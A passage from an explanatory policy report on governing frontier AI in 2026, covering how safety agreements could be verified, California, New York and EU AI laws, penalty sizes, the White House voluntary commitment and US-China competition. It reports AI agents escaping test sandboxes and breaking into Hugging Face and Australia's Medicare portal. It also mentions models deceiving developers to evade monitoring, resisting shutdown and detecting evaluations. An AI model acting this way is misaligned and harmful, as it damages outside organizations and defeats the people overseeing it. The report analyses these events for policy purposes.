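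A company could also cheat by making its model look worse. If a model gives correct tokens a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. The company could mix the model's predictions half and half with nearly useless guesses, which would lower that probability to about 1/4 and raise the reported perplexity to 4, even though the model would be no weaker. To catch this, inspectors would have to run the actual weights, which requires much of the access that would allow better tests anyway.

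Even an honest and precise perplexity score would not show whether people can control a model. Two models could predict text equally well while one accepted shutdown and the other resisted it. A sharp improvement in perplexity could serve as an early warning that triggers closer inspection, but the score would be a poor basis for deciding whether a developer may continue.

### An agreement that could work now

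The kinds of agreement that are easiest to defend in court are also, for the most part, the easiest to check.

| What developers would agree to | Legal position without an exemption | Whether outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Use common safety tests and share information about incidents | Probably lawful if open to others and limited to safety | Yes, if inspectors can test unreleased models |
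| Let independent evaluators in and publish whether each company keeps its own rules | Probably lawful if each company sets its own pace | Largely, for work the evaluators know about |
| Wait the same number of days before using a new model in research | Risky as an agreement; safer as a law or as separate decisions | Fairly well, from records of which models the agents used |
| Limit computing power for training | Risky, because it restricts what each company can produce | Partly; hidden chips and better algorithms would weaken it |
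| Stop at a common level of capability | Risky, because it limits how good a product can be | Poorly; companies gain by scoring low |

The best candidate today combines the first two rows. Developers would adopt common tests, publish their own rules for when they will wait or stop, and give independent evaluators enough access to say whether the developers followed those rules. Each developer would decide how long to wait without negotiating with the others, so Anthropic could keep its 14 days and OpenAI could choose 30. Each would still have good evidence of what the other had done.

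Some of this is already happening, as evaluators have worked separately inside both leading developers. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could do the same without an antitrust exemption, though a company that feared another suit might want a letter from the Justice Department first.

If most developers are in an assurance game, reliable evidence that the others are waiting could persuade each to wait longer, even if they have made no agreement. But a developer that expects to gain from racing against careful rivals could publish a very short waiting period, let the evaluators confirm that it had waited that long, and stay ahead of everyone who had chosen a longer one.

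## Whether laws and governments can hold every developer to the same rule

A law could set a minimum wait that no developer may shorten. None of the main AI laws in force at the end of 2026, or due soon, does this. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks of their own design. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting officials decide that a developer's safeguards aren't good enough.

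### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

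A large developer also has to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This requirement may be the most useful part of the law for keeping people in charge, because a law that covered only released products would miss much of the risk. Developers now use their best models to build the next ones, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

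California's attorney general enforces SB 53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to another firm, ZwillGen. An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. ZwillGen also notes that developers may not stop certain employees from reporting dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that large developers must register with the state and publish a framework, while every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines in New York reach $1 million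 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York is still hiring the people who will run this system. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A small office could check that every developer has filed its documents, but it would struggle to find out whether they are true. METR needed about two and a half people for 11 weeks to study one question at one cooperating company.

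Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Audits could reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, whereas an incident report comes afterward. But the audits don't begin until 2028, which is a long wait when a leading model may be out of date within months.

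The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its provider must test the model, assess and mitigate the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month.

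| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
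| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a separate office for registration and reports | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who decides whether safeguards are good enough | The developer | The developer | The developer at first, but the Commission can overrule it |

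The revenue threshold in the state laws exempts small companies from publishing a framework, but it could also exempt a dangerous company. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a frontier model and stay below the threshold. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released.

### Rewriting a framework instead of breaking it

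Under SB 53, a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework faces a civil penalty, according to a California Legislature analysis. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A company that promised a test and secretly skipped it to save time would therefore be taking a legal risk.

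The same company could remove the test from its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the new framework can be weaker than the old one. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It published the new policy and explained its reasons, which is all the law requires for such a change.

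The law doesn't require advance notice either. A developer could loosen its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The change would be hard to hide completely, because the report released with the model must describe the steps taken under the framework. But customers would already have the model by the time outsiders could object.

Enforcing a company's own promises can also discourage it from making strict ones. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if it cannot contain a risk, and another promises to "consider" stopping. If both keep training despite such a risk, only the first has broken the law. A careful lawyer would tell the first company to adopt the vaguer wording, so the law could weaken safety frameworks.

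Publicity discourages companies from dropping promises, because a company that does so has to explain itself to its employees, customers and critics, and reporters can compare its framework with those of its rivals. Anthropic supported SB 53, which suggests it didn't expect the law to punish it for being careful. Still, publicity didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, although the company got plenty of criticism.

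A law that makes developers publish and follow their own rules therefore does well at stopping them from secretly neglecting those rules, but does little to stop them from openly weakening them. Competition may cause either, but Anthropic openly cited it as a reason for weakening its rules. Even according to SB 53, "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

A law that required a certain level of safety would apply even to a developer that wanted to go back on its own safety promises. Spangler reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". If it did, no developer could gain time by dropping its promise to have one. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a kill switch, because one that turned off a single copy of a model wouldn't have been much use against 700 agents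 attacking another company.

Of these laws, the EU's duty to mitigate risk comes closest to setting a required level of mitigation. It doesn't specify how much is enough, so a company and the Commission can disagree, but the company can't settle the disagreement by rewriting its own document. However, officials may be slow or wrong. If they had written a particular safety test into law in 2024, developers might still be running it on models that can recognize when they are being tested.

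### Incidents that nobody has to report

Neither state's definition of a critical safety incident fits the accidents of 2026 well. California's covers death or injury caused by the theft of a model or by loss of control over one, and harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

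As far as anyone knows, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. It would require a report only if OpenAI's agents had used deception against OpenAI itself, and OpenAI could argue that they had merely found a way out of a badly built sandbox. The rule on theft wouldn't require a report either if a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone.

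A break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health system, shows why the gap matters. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had got into the Medicare portal, and told the Australian government on September 10 through a public mailbox. The delay was at least ten days, more than three times New York's limit. But if nobody was hurt, a law like New York's or California's might not have required a report at all.

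Both states also keep incident reports secret. California will publish a yearly summary from 2027, with the companies' names removed. Secrecy may make developers more candid, and it keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses that a company hasn't fixed. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share the reports with one another through a secure system that financial regulators already use. That would help officials, but developers would learn almost nothing about whether their rivals are careful. In an assurance game, knowing that its rivals are careful would persuade a developer to slow down.

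### What a breach costs compared with a delay

The state laws' heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of that, or about 18 hours of revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $185 million a day, so the same fine equals less than 8 minutes of its revenue. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes.

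The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover exceeds €15 million.

If delaying a new model by three weeks reduced Anthropic's sales by 5% during those weeks, the company would lose about $194 million.

| Penalty | Amount | Compared with the delay |
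|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | 0.5% of its cost |
| Later violation in New York | $3 million | 1.5% |
| EU ceiling, if annual turnover is four times the third quarter's | $2.04 billion | More than 10 times |
| EU ceiling, if turnover was only a quarter of that | $510 million | 2.6 times |

The last row matters because the EU bases the maximum fine on revenue from the previous financial year. A company that has quadrupled its revenue since then faces a maximum of about 0.75% of what it now earns. It also may not get caught, and the Commission may fine it less than the maximum. With a maximum of $510 million, the fine would deter the company from skipping the delay only if it saw more than a 38% chance of paying the full amount. In New York, even a certain fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it.

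A company that breaks the rules could still lose much more than a single state fine. California's limit applies to each violation, so a court that found many could impose a much larger total. A finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules could also lower its valuation. Basu reported that the company was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, and a 0.1% drop from $2 trillion would cost shareholders $2 billion, about as much as the EU's maximum fine. But investors might instead prefer a company that paid a $1 million fine to one that lost three weeks.

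Restricting a model's access to the EU market is a much stronger penalty than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, three months without those sales would cost it $3.4 billion at its current revenue rate, which is more than the largest possible fine. But a restriction could also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, so the Commission may be reluctant to impose one.

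In the two-developer game, if the penalty was too small, racing remained the better choice whatever the rival did. The state fines alone are probably too small to change that choice for the leading companies, but a credible threat of losing the European market might be enough.

### The "morally binding" commitment

The federal government has so far preferred promises to laws. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed a short document that news reports call either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

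The document says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should keep them from hacking other systems.
- A team inside the company should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls.
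- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution. Courts normally enforce a constitution, but Görgen points out that the auditors' reports on this agreement go to each company's own board, so no public authority receives them or can punish a company that ignores them. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for breaking the agreement without saying what they were. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced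 a way to enforce it.

An auditor who reports only to the board can still help a board that wants to know the truth. OpenAI's safety committee couldn't have stopped the tests that led to the July attack if nobody told it about them, and an outside auditor might have told it. But if the board would rather keep up with a competitor, the auditor has no one else to report to under this agreement.

Supporters of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI can fairly say that it commits some companies to more than any American law yet requires. Meta and xAI, which got the lowest grades of the leading American developers in the 2025 AI Safety Index, have both now accepted that an outsider should check their controls. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the agreement as in many ways a positive step toward a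 standard for self-regulation. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

California's SB 53 could give the agreement some legal force. The law requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the six companies agree on such practices and write them into their frameworks, the state can penalize a company that doesn't follow them. A company could avoid this by leaving the practices out or describing them vaguely, so what each signatory writes would be a useful test of how seriously it takes its promise.

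Trump has also considered a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he did not say who would sit on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been designing their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. That could make reports easier to compare, but companies that had recently had incidents would be writing the rules.

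### Why there is no federal law

Several plans for federal policy on frontier AI had appeared by the summer of 2026. The White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security on June 1, and OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) calls OpenAI's plan "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

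A national law would spare developers from following several slightly different state laws, and would still apply if a state failed to enforce its own. But if Congress copied the existing state laws, the national law would let every American developer weaken its framework. If Congress also stopped states from adding stricter requirements, such as a kill switch, the country could end up with less protection than before.

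The administration moved toward private arrangements instead. In August, leading AI companies met officials at the White House, which led to another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller labs. A developer that hasn't seen a rule cannot follow it or tell whether its rivals are following it.

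In late September, Amodei gave Senate Majority Leader John Thune suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks, according to Görgen. But Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach. A White House (2026) policy framework for AI remained a proposal.

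Voters seem more ready for rules than their representatives are. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The companies can also make their views known. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that the money changed any policy, but it was 25 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

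Courts may act sooner than Congress. In a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a California law against hacking and that its agents' autonomy doesn't excuse it. If they win, other developers will have a reason to contain their agents even if no framework requires it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that reducing the danger requires "robust legal liability" along with regulation and an end to the race. Liability applies even to a developer that has signed no agreement, but it works only if someone survives with a provable loss and the developer can pay for it.

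### Europe's first test

The European Commission may be the first public authority to use serious powers against a frontier developer. Reuters cited a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems.

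The companies may have a good defense. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI meant its tests to be closed, but its agents reached real systems. The Commission could argue that the tests therefore took place in real world conditions, and OpenAI could reply that they didn't, because the agents reached those systems by accident.

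If the companies win that argument, Europe's law could cover the models people buy but miss the stage at which several of the worst accidents of 2026 happened. An investigation could still lead the companies to improve their tests, because they would have to answer questions about them and couldn't be sure of winning. California's law avoids this problem by explicitly covering internal use, but its fines are much smaller and it gives the state no power to judge whether safeguards are adequate.

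### Companies that don't sign and models that anyone can copy

A voluntary agreement binds only the companies that choose to join it, and the others can't be accused of breaking it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch on September 29, but Microsoft isn't among the six signatories. Neither is Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model. Both companies may have good reasons for not signing, and Microsoft has drafted stricter rules of its own.

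A law can bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show its compliance in some other way.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. SB 53 treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a developer has to publish its report before or when it releases the weights. If a regulator discovered a dangerous ability a month later, it could stop a closed model from running, but it could only ask the thousands of people who had downloaded an open model to delete it.

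People who modify such a model may also fall outside the law. Under SB 53, someone is a frontier developer only if they used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A small company that downloaded a frontier model and removed its safeguards with a little extra training would use far fewer. It might break other laws, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to publish a framework or report an incident. A strict check before release is the rule most likely to work, because one company still has the only copy at that point.

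American and European laws would be hard to enforce against Chinese developers. California's SB 53 defines developers without regard to nationality, but a California court would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. The EU could block a Chinese company's service and still fail to keep the model's weights off European computers. Governments can regulate the cloud companies and businesses that run the models, which would probably cover most commercial use, but not use by hobbyists, criminals or the Chinese government.

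### Whether a slower America would hand China the lead

The most common objection to strict American rules is that China would keep developing AI. Critics argue that if American developers lost their lead, the most capable AI would belong to an authoritarian government, and people elsewhere would have even less authority over it. Amodei shares part of this worry. After the White House meeting, he said the companies must work together to "win safely".

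The objection barely applies to the current state laws, since writing a framework and filing reports takes almost no time away from research. It is much stronger against a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day pause in all progress that competitors did not match would use up nearly all of the 93-day lead over Moonshot's best open-weight model, although a wait that applied only to the newest model would use up less of it.

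It also assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed, which depends partly on American technology. They have used Nvidia chips without importing them, through data centers overseas. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

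A slowdown at home and controls on exports can support each other. If American developers went at half speed, a 93-day lead would last about six months without the chip rule, but about a year if the rule cut China's speed by a quarter. If the rule cut China's speed by half, Chinese developers wouldn't catch up at all. This is a simple calculation, and Moonshot isn't the whole of Chinese AI. Other companies may have more domestic chips, and smugglers may find a way around the rule.

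Chinese companies also learn from American models directly. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs. The practice is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

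Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the fear that China would race ahead of a slower America is less convincing, because a company that advances mainly by copying the leader can catch up but will find it much harder to pass. The fear is more convincing if distillation is only one factor, since Chinese developers can then do more by themselves. American officials therefore can't easily insist both that China depends on copying and that it would overtake American companies as soon as they slowed down.

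Export controls don't give anyone authority over the models China already has, and they may make an agreement less likely. A government that thinks its rival is trying to hold it back has more reason to build its own chips and less reason to accept inspectors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has proposed going further, with both devices that verify the location of advanced chips and offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from high-risk AI projects. Location checks could also help verify compliance with a future treaty. Threatening a rival's data centers could persuade it to stop such a project, or it could start a crisis in which both sides put AI in charge of their weapons.

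A further reply is that winning is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. This argument depends on loss of control being likely, so it is weak for someone who puts the chance at 1% and fears Chinese power more. Supporters of an international halt to superintelligence concede that America would give up its lead, but they consider a race more dangerous. As in the models of competing states, the disagreement is mostly about how the danger of losing control of AI compares with the danger of Chinese power.

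### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both statements are compatible with almost any pace of development.

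The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. If both governments meant it, such an agreement would address one of the cases in which competition most directly threatens human authority. But a person could be "involved" by approving a machine's recommendation in three seconds, and neither government has offered to let the other check whether it complies.

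Other countries have proposed wider agreements. Britain wants a compact through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the European Union, and Singapore wants a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. Such forums can include nearly every government with a frontier developer, but they tend to work by consensus, so the government that least wants a limit has the most influence over it. Framework conventions also usually begin with principles and leave binding limits for later, as the UN's 1992 climate convention did, and with AI there may not be much time to add those limits.

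The most practical step so far, though a small one, is a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. Axios reported that the United States announced it, along with a dialogue on AI, after an earlier summit in September. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. Regular use would also give each government some evidence of how the other's developers behave when they lose control of a model. The channel doesn't require anyone to slow down, which is probably why both governments could accept it.
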